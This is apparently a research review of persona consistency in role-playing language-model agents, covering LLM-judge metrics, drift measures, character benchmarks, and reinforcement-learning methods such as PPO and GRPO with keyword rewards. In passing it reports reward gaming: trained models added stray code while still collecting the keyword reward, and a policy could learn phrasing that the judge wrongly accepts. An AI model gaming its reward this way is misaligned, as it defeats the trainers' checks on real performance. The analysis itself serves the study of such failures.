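An agent can contradict its assigned persona while remaining consistent with itself. In open-ended conversation, Llama 8B scored 0.992 on line-to-line consistency, which measures whether its lines agree with each other, but only 0.619 on prompt-to-line consistency, which measures whether they agree with its profile. Abdulhai and colleagues also report that line-to-line scores rose in longer conversations while prompt-to-line scores fell. Their explanation is that lines that contradict the profile generally agree with each other. A reward for line-to-line consistency alone would therefore also reward an agent that consistently contradicts its profile.

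Prompt-to-line consistency causes a different error because it judges each line in isolation. In the sample transcript, the agent who replaced his Wisconsin childhood with a career in search and rescue spoke five lines. The judge failed the two that described the false biography and the rescue work. It passed the other three, in which he kept discussing the non-profit he had invented, because each sounded like something an environmentalist might say. He scored 0.6, although a reader of the whole conversation would probably have failed every line.

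Another reason the Q&A measure is lenient is that the question prompt repeats the profile, so the agent can look up the answers no matter how far its conversation has drifted from it. When Qwen3 32B played a patient, it answered about 77% of the questions correctly, but the judge passed only 46% of its lines.

### Do people agree with the judge?

Abdulhai and colleagues checked the judge, Llama 3.1 70B, against 30 human annotators, who rated the consistency of 75 dialogue snippets from 1 to 6. Ratings of 4 or more counted as "consistent". The table gives the percentage of cases in which the judge and the annotators agreed, with kappa in brackets.

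| Measure | Open-ended chat | Education | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-to-line | 74.6% (0.504) | 90.0% (0.697) | 88.2% (0.453) |
| Line-to-line | 94.3% (0.470) | 89.8% (0.713) | 89.8% (0.671) |
| Q&A | 49.6% (0.504) | 71.9% (0.459) | 78.2% (0.444) |

Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. If two raters each call 90% of lines consistent, they will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of lines even if neither reads them. Observed agreement of 88% then gives a kappa of only 0.06/0.18, or 0.33. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The paper uses Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters.

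The paper's tables give an average kappa of 0.552 between the judge and the humans and 0.303 among the humans themselves, but its text gives 0.400 and 0.063. One table cell is also suspect, because kappa can't be higher than raw agreement, so a kappa of 0.504 and a raw agreement of 49.6% can't describe the same set of judgements.

A judge can agree with a group of human raters more closely than the raters agree with each other, because individual quirks cancel out in the group. Abdulhai and colleagues are therefore generous in concluding that the judge is more reliable than human raters. The low agreement among the raters also means that people don't share a clear idea of what counts as inconsistent, and no judge can be accurate about something so loosely defined.

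The prompt-to-line row matters most for use as a reward, because Abdulhai and colleagues later train with that measure. Its three figures average 84%, so the judge and humans differ on about one line in six. If those errors are random, they only slow training, but a policy can learn to exploit them if they follow a pattern.

When Llama 3.1 70B both played the patient and acted as judge, it rated only 64% of its own lines as consistent with the profile. Some of those ratings may be wrong, but they suggest that a model can detect lapses it fails to avoid. This is encouraging, because a judge that missed all of the policy's lapses couldn't provide a reward for avoiding them.

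### Measuring drift without a judge

Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, a system for generating long dialogues between models, measure drift by comparing an agent with its earlier self. Before the conversation, the agent answers three questions: what values guide its decisions, how it copes with stress, and what motivates it at this stage of life. At set turns the researchers repeat the questions in a separate call, so that the answers don't enter the conversation. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, $E(A)$, whose direction reflects the answer's meaning. Drift at turn $t$ is

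$$\text{Drift}_t = 1 - \cos\big(E(A_0),\, E(A_t)\big)$$

where $A_0$ is the answer from before the conversation. Vectors pointing the same way give 0, and a cosine of 0.9 gives a drift of 0.1.

The area under the drift curve adds up drift over the conversation. Suppose two agents both have a drift of 0.1 at turn 20, but at turn 10 the first was already at 0.1 and the second was still at 0. Connecting the measurements with straight lines gives areas of 1.5 and 0.5. The first agent's area is larger because it spent much longer away from its starting point.

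The method takes little compute and, unlike an all-or-nothing judge, gives a graded score. It assumes that rewording an answer barely changes its vector. It also measures drift from the agent's first answers, so an agent that misread its profile from the start and never changed would show no drift.

Luo and Laban's own experiment shows how much the probes can miss. They tested labelling every message in the history as the agent's own or its partner's. With GPT-4o-mini on both sides, the labels lowered drift by only 0.024 to 0.042, depending on the question. But human annotators found "echoing", in which a speaker takes over its partner's role (a client starts giving advice, for instance), in 82% of the sampled conversations without the labels and in none with them. An agent can apparently swap roles and still describe its values in much the same way.

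In the same experiment, a Qwen judge agreed with the humans 86% of the time on conversations with ordinary labels, where echoing was common, and 97% of its flags were correct. With the new labels, the humans found no echoing in any of the nine model pairings, but the judge still falsely flagged between 3% and 24% of conversations. A reward based on an LLM judge could develop the same problem during training. As real failures become rare, a larger share of the judge's flags will be false, so its accuracy before training would be a poor guide to its accuracy afterwards.

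People had less trouble judging echoing than consistency. Two annotators agreed about echoing in 92% of 200 conversations, with a kappa of 0.72. The judge and humans agreed slightly more often on line-to-line consistency in open-ended chat, at 94.3%, but with a kappa of only 0.470. The two studies used different versions of kappa, but the second value is probably lower because contradictions between lines were rare, so most of the agreement could be expected by chance.

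### Four benchmarks and how to read their scores

Researchers who train models to play characters usually report results on public benchmarks. *CharacterBench* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests replies from 3,956 characters, including fictional figures, celebrities, friends and psychologists. *CoSER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) draws on 17,966 characters from 771 books. RAIDEN tests knowledge and conversational skill, and *RAIDEN-R1* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses it for both training and evaluation. According to Tang and colleagues, SocialBench has 500 characters and tests social abilities such as self-awareness and emotion perception.

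| Benchmark | What the model does | Scorer | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| CharacterBench | Writes one reply after about 11 turns | A judge model trained on human scores | Up to 5 |
| CoSER | Plays out a long scene from a book | An LLM judge that lists flaws | 0–100 |
| RAIDEN | Writes one reply that tests a stated ability | An LLM judge | Percentage correct |
| SocialBench | Picks or writes an answer after a dialogue | An answer key for the multiple-choice part | Percentage correct for that part |

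CharacterBench uses pointed questions because ordinary conversation reveals little about a character. For example, a user might ask a character from 17th-century England about computers, which the character shouldn't know about. The benchmark scores 11 dimensions, including memory, factual accuracy, emotion and human-likeness. The 18 models in the original test averaged between 3.2 and 3.9, so a gain of 0.1 is about a seventh of that range. Two of the dimensions concern morality, and one of them gives credit for staying moral even when the profile describes an immoral character, so a model can lose points for playing a villain convincingly.

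CoSER comes closest to testing a whole performance. Its judge looks for flaws in storyline consistency, human-likeness, character fidelity and storyline quality, and rates each flaw's severity from 1 to 5. Each dimension's score starts at 100 and falls with each flaw. However, researchers run the test in different ways. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026) describes a procedure in which the model under test plays every character in the scene, with a limit of, for example, 18 turns. In *Adversarial Closed-Loop Curriculum for Evolving Role-Playing Agents* (2026), GPT-4o plays the other side for 30 turns and then judges. *ACTOR* (2026) uses GPT-5.6-Luna for both jobs and explicitly avoids comparing its absolute scores with the original ones. CoSER scores can therefore be compared within a paper but seldom between papers.

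RAIDEN attaches a stated aim and a reference response to each turn. Its script-based knowledge category tests facts from the character's profile, and its conversation memory category tests facts from earlier in the dialogue. Other categories test whether the character notices a false claim about itself and whether it can move a topic forward. In the RAIDEN-R1 experiments, with Claude 3.5 as the judge, an untrained Qwen2.5 14B scored 86.6% on script-based knowledge and 37.3% on moving a topic forward, a gap that a single average would hide. Even the factual categories can penalise good acting. If a user congratulates a character on 385 awards and the profile gives 374, the correct test response is to fix the number, but a polite character might let the mistake pass.

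SocialBench's multiple-choice questions can be scored without a judge, but recognising a suitable answer is easier than writing one. Zhou and colleagues had ten people talk with ten models for at least 20 turns each and rank them. The rank correlation with the human ranking was 0.73 for CharacterBench and 0.38 for SocialBench, and SocialBench's fell to 0.04 for characters from outside fiction. The comparison was small, used models from 2024, and was run by the team that created CharacterBench.

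Zhou and colleagues' tests of judges are more useful for designing a reward. In Chinese, GPT-4o's scores correlated with human scores at 0.75 for factual accuracy but only 0.12 for human-likeness, compared with 0.73 and 0.29 in English. Their own judge, trained on human ratings, averaged 0.68 in Chinese and 0.64 in English. When the researchers didn't tell it which fact was at issue, its correlation on memory questions in Chinese dropped from 0.80 to 0.32. Newer judges may do better throughout, but reward designers can already apply this result by giving the judge a specific fact to check instead of asking for a general impression.

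Another common precaution is to use several judges. *PersonaArena* (2026) uses three, and adds a fourth model when they disagree too much. A panel can expose an unreliable result, as it did with the average drift gap in Ding and colleagues' coding sessions. But if all the judges make the same error, the panel can't correct it, and a rule based on disagreement won't detect it.

### A stable character and a good one

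An agent playing Alex that answers every question with "I just got lucky" scores 1.0 on both prompt-to-line and line-to-line consistency. Its Q&A score can also be perfect, because it answers the Q&A questions separately, with the profile in its context.

A better portrayal of Alex can get a lower score. Suppose he credits luck for six lines, until the therapist asks who rebuilt the company's servers overnight. He grudgingly admits that he did and that it was hard, and he maintains this for the last four lines. A strict judge would mark those four lines as inconsistent with his profile, for a score of 0.6. If it also found that they conflicted with his earlier talk of luck, line-to-line consistency would be 5/9, or 0.56.

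Abdulhai and colleagues published transcripts that contain milder versions of both cases. One agent plays Deborah, a community worker from West Virginia. She thanks her partner for sharing a passion for nature and calls it inspiring, and the judge passes the line. Soon afterwards she repeats her partner's sentence word for word, and the judge flags it only because it mentions the parks of Duluth, a city with no connection to her. Without the place name, the copied line might have passed too.

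Another agent plays Henry, a construction manager who hides his feelings behind humour. He brushes off four questions from his therapist, but after the fifth he admits he is afraid people will find out he isn't as put together as he pretends to be. The judge marks this line inconsistent because Henry is supposed to be reluctant to express emotion. But a guarded man can open up a little under patient questioning and still be in character, especially in therapy, which is meant to encourage this. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may penalise such justified changes.

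Their model comparison also shows signs of the bias towards blandness. Mistral 7B scored 0.955 on prompt-to-line consistency in open-ended conversation, far above Llama 8B's 0.619. The researchers observed that Llama's dialogue was much more diverse, and suggest a trade-off between richness and stability. An agent that makes more specific claims has more chances to contradict its profile.

Some tests penalise blandness. CoSER's judge can count a lack of initiative as a flaw. Luo and Laban check whether a persona is recognisable by taking everything a client said in one conversation and finding the most similar other conversation. In most of their model pairings, that conversation came from the same persona more than 90% of the time, though in one pairing the figure was only 50%. With shuffled labels it was 2%, and it would be close to that if every client sounded alike. However, a high score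 may depend heavily on subject matter, because each persona has its own concern, and two conversations about retirement will be similar whoever is speaking.

LifeChoices, which *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) uses alongside CoSER, tests character fidelity by giving the model a character's biography, a situation and several options, and asking it to pick what the character chose in the book. Each question has a definite answer, so a vague reply gets no credit, but a model might answer correctly by remembering the plot.

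Neither test can distinguish a justified change from drift. To do that, a judge would need the conversation as well as the profile, and would have to decide whether anything the therapist said explains Henry's new openness. Human ratings may not be a reliable standard for training such a judge, because agreement between raters on the mental health dialogues was low (kappa = 0.259).

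## What does reinforcement learning over whole conversations achieve?

Reinforcement learning can make a model contradict its profile far less often, even in long conversations. The best evidence is an experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, in which it made simulated patients and students contradict their profiles much less after imitation alone had not helped. For casual chat, imitation worked just as well. The evidence that the trained characters are also more realistic is weaker, because the main test used the same score as the training.

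### Early rewards for consistency

Researchers were rewarding consistency before today's chat models existed. To do so, they first needed a program that could recognise contradictions. *Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (2018) treats this as the standard language task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. For instance, "I don't have a car" contradicts a profile that mentions driving a Honda. The paper's dataset labels pairs of sentences from Persona-Chat, a collection of conversations in which crowdworkers played characters from short profiles.

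In *Generating Persona Consistent Dialogues by Exploiting Natural Language Inference*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on these labels and used it to reward a dialogue model. High classifier confidence that a reply entailed a sentence in the profile raised the reward, and high confidence that it contradicted one lowered it. The score from a second classifier, trained to distinguish the model's replies from human ones, made up 40% of the reward.

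Song and colleagues measured the result with a third classifier that was not used in training. Contradictions fell from 12.1% of replies to 5.6%. Without the reward for naturalness, contradictions still fell to 7.2%, but the replies became less fluent and their share of distinct word pairs dropped by more than a third.

Each of those rewards concerned a single reply. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *You Impress Me*, also counted what happened later in the conversation. Their P² Bot practised by talking to a frozen copy of itself. A separate network scored how closely each line related to its speaker's profile, and a line by the learner earned a share of the scores that followed, including the partner's:

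$$R(a_n) = r(a_n) + \gamma\, r(x_{n+1}) + \gamma^2\, r(a_{n+1}) + \dots$$

Here $a$ stands for the learner's lines, $x$ for the partner's, and $\gamma$ was 0.5. Suppose the learner asks about hobbies and the partner's answer scores 1 for matching the partner's own profile. The question then earns 0.5, even if it reveals nothing about the learner. Liu and colleagues call this mutual persona perception. It rewards two speakers for getting to know each other, which is more than avoiding contradictions. (The full reward also included scores for natural language and for fitting the context.)

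Human raters gave their top mark, which required consistency with the persona, to 26.2% of P² Bot's replies and to no more than 4.3% of those from either of two other systems. Those systems differed from P² Bot in more than reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. After self-play, the model's word overlap with human replies rose only slightly, from 18.1% to 19.1%. The self-play conversations lasted only three turns, and after repeated rounds of training they sometimes became repetitive.

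### Rewarding lines that people have already written

Both methods require the model to generate new dialogue throughout training, which takes a lot of computation, and both need an extra reward to keep its language natural. Shea and Yu (2023), in *Building Persona Consistent Dialogue Agents with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this by training on about 42,000 lines from Persona-Chat. They matched each line with a profile sentence and its human label from the inference dataset. A line received a reward of +1 if it entailed the profile sentence and −1 if it contradicted it. They left out neutral lines.

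A fluent human line can serve as a bad example if it contradicts the speaker's profile. In one case, a speaker mentions growing up in a very small town, and the line gets a reward of −1 when the profile gives London as the speaker's birthplace. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has no such penalty for contradictions.

Each line changes the model's weights in proportion to

$$w\, r\, \nabla \log \pi(a\mid s), \qquad w = \frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)}$$

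where $s$ is the profile and the conversation so far, $a$ is the line, and $r$ is its reward. The gradient $\nabla \log \pi$ is the direction of change that makes the line more probable. The importance weight $w$ corrects for the fact that people wrote these lines and the model didn't. It compares the line's probability under the model, $\pi$, with its probability under whatever process produced the data, $\pi_b$.

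Since $\pi_b$ is unknown, an earlier method called GOLD assumes that all the recorded lines were equally likely, so $w$ is just the model's own probability for the line. Because these probabilities vary enormously, a few lines can dominate an update, and the direction of training then depends too much on which lines are in the batch (the variance problem).

Shea and Yu propose a simpler weight called VaRMI. Their model had already learned to imitate good lines, so they assume it gives those lines about the same probability as people do, and they set $w$ to 1 for good lines. For contradictory lines, $w$ is still the model's own probability. Suppose the model gives two good lines probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01, and two contradictory lines 0.2 and 0.02 (real lines have much lower probabilities). GOLD would count the first good line fifty times as much as the second, while VaRMI counts them equally.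 VaRMI still penalizes the first contradictory line more heavily than the second, because the model is more likely to write it.

About half of the lines in the data were good. Fixing the weights of the good lines at 1 cut the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) from 3.81 to 1.91. This also introduces bias, because a weight of 1 is wrong wherever the model hasn't learned to write like the people in the data.

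Shea and Yu applied both methods to the three-billion-parameter version of Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3. In one test, the model ranked 31 possible next lines in each of 542 dialogues. The original model put a contradictory line first in 30.6% of cases, compared with 19.9% after GOLD and 20.3% after VaRMI. A version trained online with a reward like Song and colleagues' didn't improve, at 31.2%, but its contradiction classifier was trained on general text rather than dialogue, so this is weak evidence against online training.

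The human evaluation showed a difference between GOLD and VaRMI that did not appear in the ranking test. Ninety people each chatted with one of the three bots for at least seven turns before seeing its profile. Ratings were on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Bot | Consistency with persona | Quality of conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.66 | 3.18 |
| Trained with GOLD | 4.23 | 2.72 |
| Trained with VaRMI | 3.99 | 3.35 |

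These figures include a statistical correction for strict and lenient raters. Without it, VaRMI's gains aren't significant. The GOLD bot was the most consistent of the three and the worst to talk to. This pattern is clearer, because users also complained that the bot ignored them and kept talking about its persona. In one conversation, its profile described a Catholic nurse who loves pizza. When asked how often it went to confession, the bot said it went every time it ate pizza, which doesn't contradict the profile.

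### Training the patient instead of the therapist

Abdulhai and colleagues trained the model that played the human and held the therapist, teacher or chat partner fixed. Researchers who train a therapist or teacher model on simulated people normally treat the simulated person as a fixed part of the environment.

Each action is one utterance, which the policy generates from its instructions, its profile and the dialogue so far. The reward is the utterance's prompt-to-line score from the judge, Llama 3.1 70B, and PPO updates the policy.

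The paper describes these training conversations in two ways. In the main text, the model generates complete dialogues between updates, and the judge scores them. In the appendix, the model produces the next line after a given history. A model that only continues recorded histories, even long ones, gets much less practice at recovering from its own earlier mistakes than one that writes the whole dialogue.

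The three tasks define consistency differently:

- The 100 patients, which GPT-4o-mini wrote from clinical sources, have conditions such as depression, anxiety or grief. A consistent patient keeps showing the condition while receiving advice and sympathy.
- The 27 students each combine a level of education with a way of learning. One is a pupil at elementary school who learns through stories and asks for anecdotes. A consistent student sticks to that preference even when the teacher uses another method.
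- The 100 chat partners have long biographies with a family, a job, hobbies and opinions. A consistent partner doesn't contradict them.

The trained model was Llama 8B. (The main text specifies version 3.1 for both this model and the untrained baseline, while the appendix mostly specifies version 3.) It first went through SFT on conversations generated by Llama 8B, Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B. KTO and PPO both started from the SFT model, so the difference between SFT and PPO shows what the reward added.

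The gains are over a reasonable baseline, an untrained model that was carefully prompted. Its prompt contained the profile on every turn, along with reminders of its role, and the researchers regenerated replies in which the model forgot it.

| Training | Open conversation | Education | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.619 | 0.824 | 0.657 |
| SFT | 0.980 | 0.826 | 0.561 |
| SFT, then KTO | 0.968 | 0.585 | 0.339 |
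| SFT, then PPO | 0.981 | 0.994 | 0.904 |

Compared with no training, PPO raised the consistency score by a relative 58.5% in open conversation (from 0.619 to 0.981), 20.6% in education and 37.6% in mental health. The paper's summary gives the reduction in inconsistency as "over 55%", but the reductions calculated from the table are larger. The share of inconsistent lines fell by 95% in open conversation (from 38.1% to 1.9%), 97% in education and 72% in mental health. The 55% figure is closest to the 58.5% rise in consistency, which is a different quantity.

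The 58.5% gain is also the weakest evidence of the three for reinforcement learning, because SFT had already produced nearly all of it. On their project page, Abdulhai and colleagues likewise claim a clear advantage for reinforcement learning over SFT only on the more complex tasks, such as therapy and education.

In those two tasks the reward made a large difference. SFT left the students' scores unchanged and lowered the patients', while PPO raised both above 0.9. But the comparison puts SFT at a disadvantage, because the researchers trained the SFT models on all the generated conversations, including lines the judge had failed. In the mental health data, these made up about a third of the lines from Llama and Gemma and 14% of those from Mistral. A stronger baseline would use the same judge without reinforcement learning, by running SFT only on the lines that passed, and it might close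 some of the gap.

KTO did worse than no training in two of the three tasks, and the paper doesn't explain why. This may be because KTO is an offline method and can't correct mistakes that first appear during training. But Shea and Yu also trained offline, on recorded lines, and their model improved while the online version didn't. In each study the researchers' preferred method did better, but they may have tuned the alternative less carefully. The two studies don't settle whether persona training needs to be online.

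Online training takes more time and hardware. For each task, SFT took about half an hour and KTO about five hours, each on at least two high-end GPUs. PPO took about ten hours and used up to five GPUs, two of which only ran the judge.

### Does the gain last?

The patients are the best test of persistence because, without training, they steadily lose their persona. The lengths below are measured in utterances, counting both speakers.

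| Utterances | No training | SFT | KTO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.738 | 0.673 | 0.580 | 0.953 |
| 20 | 0.680 | 0.573 | 0.380 | 0.900 |
| 40 | 0.638 | 0.473 | 0.225 | 0.884 |
| 60 | 0.571 | 0.523 | 0.170 | 0.877 |

PPO's advantage over the untrained model grows from 0.215 at 10 utterances to 0.306 at 60. Abdulhai and colleagues describe PPO's consistency as stable or improving with length. That is fair for the students, who never score below 0.990, and the chat partners, who never score below 0.970, but the patients' consistency still slips.

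Each score averages over a whole conversation, so it understates how bad the last part is. If the first 40 utterances of the longest conversations scored the same as the 40-utterance conversations, the patients' lines in the last 20 would average about 0.86 with PPO and 0.44 without training. The estimate is rough because there were only ten conversations of each length, but the difference is too large to be due to sampling error.

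In open conversation, the untrained model's score rose from 0.488 to 0.714 as the conversation got longer, so there was no decline for training to prevent. Before training, the model often invented a different biography from the start, and training fixed this.

### Training and testing with the same judge

Song and colleagues tested their model with a new classifier, but Abdulhai and colleagues used the same judge and measure for both the reward and the main test. If PPO trained the model to produce a kind of line that the judge wrongly accepts, the score would rise in both training and testing.

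The education transcripts suggest that the judge does make errors of this kind. Its instructions were to explain its view of a line and then answer "yes" if the line contradicted the profile. In the two transcripts that scored 0.4 and 0.8, it answered "yes" to four lines, each time just after explaining that the line fitted the student. In the transcript with a perfect score, it described three of the five lines as contradictory. The judge seems to have confused "yes, it contradicts" with "yes, it fits". Such mistakes can't be typical, because the judge and human raters agreed on 90% of education lines. Still, the judge failed only 17.6% of the untrained student's lines, and some of those judgements may have been wrong. Part of the rise to 0.994 could then come from a style of writing that is easier for the judge to classify.

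The other two measures could have served as a check. Abdulhai and colleagues planned to compute all three for the trained models but reported only prompt-to-line consistency. It is therefore unclear whether a trained patient still contradicts its own earlier lines, which the untrained Llama patients did fairly often. They suggest training with all three measures together as one possible extension.

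Of the 75 excerpts that people rated in the human study, 30 came from trained models, ten per task. The paper states that the ratings of these 30 support the improvement but doesn't report them separately, so we don't know how much improvement the raters saw. Even with those figures, ten excerpts per task could confirm only a large effect.

Two further tests looked for damage. On AlpacaEval 2, which measures how well a model follows ordinary instructions, the trained model won 22.5% of comparisons and the original 22.9%. Training hadn't spoiled the model for general use, but the test involves no role-play. For the other test, GPT-4o-mini rated ten conversations per task on qualities such as coherence:

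| Quality | Open conversation | Education | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 96% | 90% | 50% |
| Quality of persona | 92% | 80% | 65% |
| Adaptivity | 72% | 75% | 40% |
| Informativeness | 72% | 55% | 35% |

The patients scored 0.904 for consistency, but they adapted poorly to what the therapist said, and their conversations got only half the maximum score for coherence. There are no ratings for the untrained model, so training may not have caused these problems. But the ratings do show that a patient can agree with its profile in nine lines out of ten and still be a poor conversation partner, like GOLD's pizza-loving nurse.

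The tests were also narrow. Abdulhai and colleagues evaluated each method on ten personas from the existing set, in conversation with the original task agent, so the scores don't show how the model would play a new kind of patient or cope with a therapist who asks different questions. The researchers also didn't train a therapist or teacher on the improved simulations to find out whether it does better with people, although that step motivates the work.

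A less cooperative conversation partner might well expose more contradictions. PICon, a 2026 evaluation whose abstract appears on OpenTrain, asks persona agents chains of linked questions and compares them with 63 human participants. It tests whether their answers agree with each other, with facts about the world, and with their answers to the same questions at another time. All seven groups of agents, including systems previously reported as highly consistent, fell short of the humans on all three. PICon suggests that agents that score highly in friendly conversations may be less consistent under questioning, though it did not replicate the training experiment.

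### Real people change

The reward also treats consistency as staying the same, but people change their minds, learn, and talk differently as they come to trust someone. Therapy and teaching are meant to bring about such changes, so a simulated patient who is as hopeless after a good session as before isn't necessarily realistic.

A simulated patient who never responds is as poor a partner for training a therapist model as one who recovers at once. In both cases, thoughtful and clumsy questions bring the same result, so the therapist model can't learn which are better. A useful simulation has to respond at least a little to thoughtful questions while resisting clumsy ones.

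Abdulhai and colleagues accept the objection. They describe their view of identity as narrow and static, and acknowledge that natural variation is a sign of realism in counselling and ordinary conversation. They leave change to future work, in which characters could develop and adapt to their circumstances. They also propose measuring consistency across several sessions, where the assumption of a static identity is hardest to defend, since a patient in the tenth session should remember the ninth and may reasonably have changed because of it.

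The assumption is easier to justify for a single conversation, because severe depression doesn't lift within 60 utterances. A reward that prevents sudden recoveries corrects a more serious error than the one it introduces. Smaller changes are harder to judge, such as when Henry, the guarded construction manager, admits to a fear after his therapist's fifth question.

A developer could write such changes into the profile, for instance by stating that Henry opens up slightly when someone is patient with him. The judge in this experiment couldn't apply that rule, because it receives each line without the rest of the conversation.

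## How can knowledge and reasoning in character be rewarded?

A model can avoid contradicting its profile without remembering much about the character or reasoning as the character would. To reward memory and reasoning directly, a trainer has to recognise a right answer, but role-play rarely has a single right answer. If someone asks Hermione Granger what she thinks of a new teacher, dozens of different replies would suit her.

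Researchers have therefore looked for parts of a reply that a program can check, such as a word that every correct reply must contain. Rewards based on these checks have made characters better at recalling facts, but it is much less clear that models have learned to reason as the character would.

### Ordinary reasoning can make role-play worse

Reasoning models write out their thoughts before they answer, which helps them greatly in mathematics and programming. *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability* (Feng, Dou and Kong, 2025) tested whether this also helps with role-play, using 24 models and six benchmarks. Seventeen of the models were ordinary chat models, which took each test twice, once answering directly and once when prompted to reason step by step. The other seven were reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1.

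The clearest loss was on CroSS-MR, a multiple-choice test of why a character made a decision. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the scores of 16 of the 17 chat models, and their average accuracy fell from 52.5% to 42.8%. On CharacterEval, where a trained scoring model rates written replies, scores fell for ten models and rose for seven, and the average barely changed. On RoleBench's role-specific questions in English, 16 of the 17 improved and the average over all 17 rose by 3.2 points, but that test measures only word overlap with a reference answer.

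Four of the reasoning models, which were trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, scored 11 to 13 points lower on CroSS-MR than chat models of the same family and size. But another reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, did as well as its chat counterpart (62.0% and 61.8%). Feng and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are unsuitable for role-play, but these mixed results support only the weaker "not necessarily" in their title.

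Feng and colleagues also read cases in which reasoning had made one model's answer worse, and identified two causes. In attention diversion, the model concentrates on the problem and neglects the character. In style drift, the orderly, formal language of the reasoning carries over into the reply. Style drift can't explain the loss on CroSS-MR, where the model only has to choose an option. Attention diversion might, though the researchers didn't test it separately. *Thinking in Character* (2025) addresses both problems by training models on thoughts that start from the character's emotions and motives. Feng and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning with rewards designed for role-play, and warn that such rewards mustn't let the model take shortcuts.

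### Checking for a keyword

RAIDEN-R1, by Wang and colleagues, addresses the lack of reference answers by training on questions that a single fact can settle. In their example, a user recalls that the character comes from Fujian, a Chinese province, and asks which city. A correct reply must name Fuzhou, whatever its tone.

The simpler of Wang and colleagues' two checks searches the reply for a single keyword. A reply scores 1 if it contains the keyword and 0 otherwise. To make sure the keyword was indispensable, they excluded yes-or-no questions and accepted only keywords that named a distinct thing. They also collected answers to each question from four models and kept the keyword only if it appeared in all four answers.

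The simple check would fail some correct replies, such as one that gives the city as Rongcheng, another name for Fuzhou. For questions whose answers have several names, one language model lists equivalent keywords and a second removes the unsuitable ones. The first model then writes a short Python function that accepts a reply containing any word on the list. Wang and colleagues tested each function on ten existing replies and kept it if it agreed with a language model's verdicts on more than 70% of them, so a function that disagreed on two of the ten could still supply rewards.

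Neither check covers the rest of the reply, so "I've never set foot in Fuzhou" would receive the full reward. During training, models began to add stray content such as pieces of code, which didn't reduce their reward as long as the keyword was there. Wang and colleagues responded by tightening a separate format reward, which already required the model to put its reasoning between two markers, followed by the character's reply. The output now also had to be more than 70% Chinese characters and avoid repeating certain special tokens. This rules out code, but an irrelevant paragraph in Chinese would still pass.

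They trained Qwen2.5 14B with GRPO on about 2,000 questions. Half came from the RAIDEN benchmark, and most of the others were questions the untrained model had answered wrongly. For comparison, they ran SFT on the same data. They also tried a "cold start", in which the model imitated 10,000 examples of written reasoning before GRPO. The table gives the percentage of test replies that Claude 3.5 judged correct.

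| Ability | Untrained | SFT | GRPO | Cold start | Cold start, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts from the profile | 86.59 | 77.17 | 88.04 | 71.74 | 82.97 |
| Facts from the conversation | 80.25 | 86.92 | 88.65 | 53.78 | 76.89 |
| Noticing false claims about itself | 84.75 | 71.19 | 81.36 | 63.56 | 62.71 |
| Respecting the limits of its knowledge | 62.77 | 42.68 | 51.44 | 48.78 | 36.59 |
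| Moving a topic forward | 37.31 | 7.46 | 35.82 | 50.75 | 40.30 |
| Changing the topic | 86.84 | 15.79 | 84.21 | 92.11 | 86.84 |

GRPO clearly improved memory of the conversation, from 80.25% to 88.65%. The gain on facts from the profile, from 86.59% to 88.04%, is too small to mean much. All five percentages reported for profile facts are consistent with a test of 276 questions, so the gain would be four more correct answers.

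The score for respecting the limits of the character's knowledge fell from 62.77% to 51.44%. This loss is larger than either of the gains, although Wang and colleagues describe performance on the other abilities as comparable. The training questions may have taught the character that it always knows the answer, since each had a definite answer and admitting ignorance never earned a reward. SFT on the same questions lowered the score even further, as did GRPO after the cold start, which suggests that the questions caused more of the drop than reinforcement learning did. Adding questions that the character shouldn't be able to answer might fix this.

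SFT did much more damage elsewhere. The score for changing the topic, for example, fell from 86.84% to 15.79%. Wang and colleagues point out that the reference replies were dated in style and mostly concerned memory. SFT trains the model to copy the whole reply, including its faults, while the keyword reward leaves the model free to write everything except the keywords in its own way. SFT on the model's own replies that passed the keyword check would have had this advantage too.

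The cold start failed even though its examples were prepared with some care. DeepSeek-R1 produced the reasoning, usually more than 500 tokens, which was then condensed and rewritten as the character's inner monologue. Claude 3.5 wrote the replies because DeepSeek-R1's were repetitive and drifted off topic. Training on these examples made the model better at handling topics but much worse at remembering facts. GRPO then recovered some of the loss, but both kinds of factual memory stayed below the untrained model's level. The model trained with GRPO alone had no such examples to imitate, and its reasoning averaged only 30 tokens.

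### Declaring what matters

A keyword shows that the character has the right fact, but not how it reached that fact. In Character-R1, Tang and colleagues try to reward part of the reasoning itself. Before replying, the model must declare its "cognitive focus" by choosing one or more of ten labels, such as knowledge, emotion, worldview or memory, and adding a short description.

One example is a birthday cake that has turned into a villain. When a user asks what kind of cake it was originally, the trained model declares the focus "knowledge" with the description "original form", then answers in character that it was a fresh cream fruit cake with a pure heart.

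The first reward is for a label that exactly matches the correct one. The second scores the description with BLEU-1, which measures the share of its words that also occur in a reference text and penalises output that is too short. If the reference were "original flavour", then "original form" would score 0.5, because one of its two words matches. The third compares the finished reply with a reference reply by word overlap. Tang and colleagues intend this as a loose guide, since the model can still earn the other rewards with different wording.

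These rewards vary by different amounts. A label is right or wrong, while overlap scores may all lie close together. Tang and colleagues therefore rescale each type of reward $k$:

$$z_k = \frac{r_k - m_{g,k}}{s_{g,k}}, \qquad R = \sum_k w_k\, z_k$$

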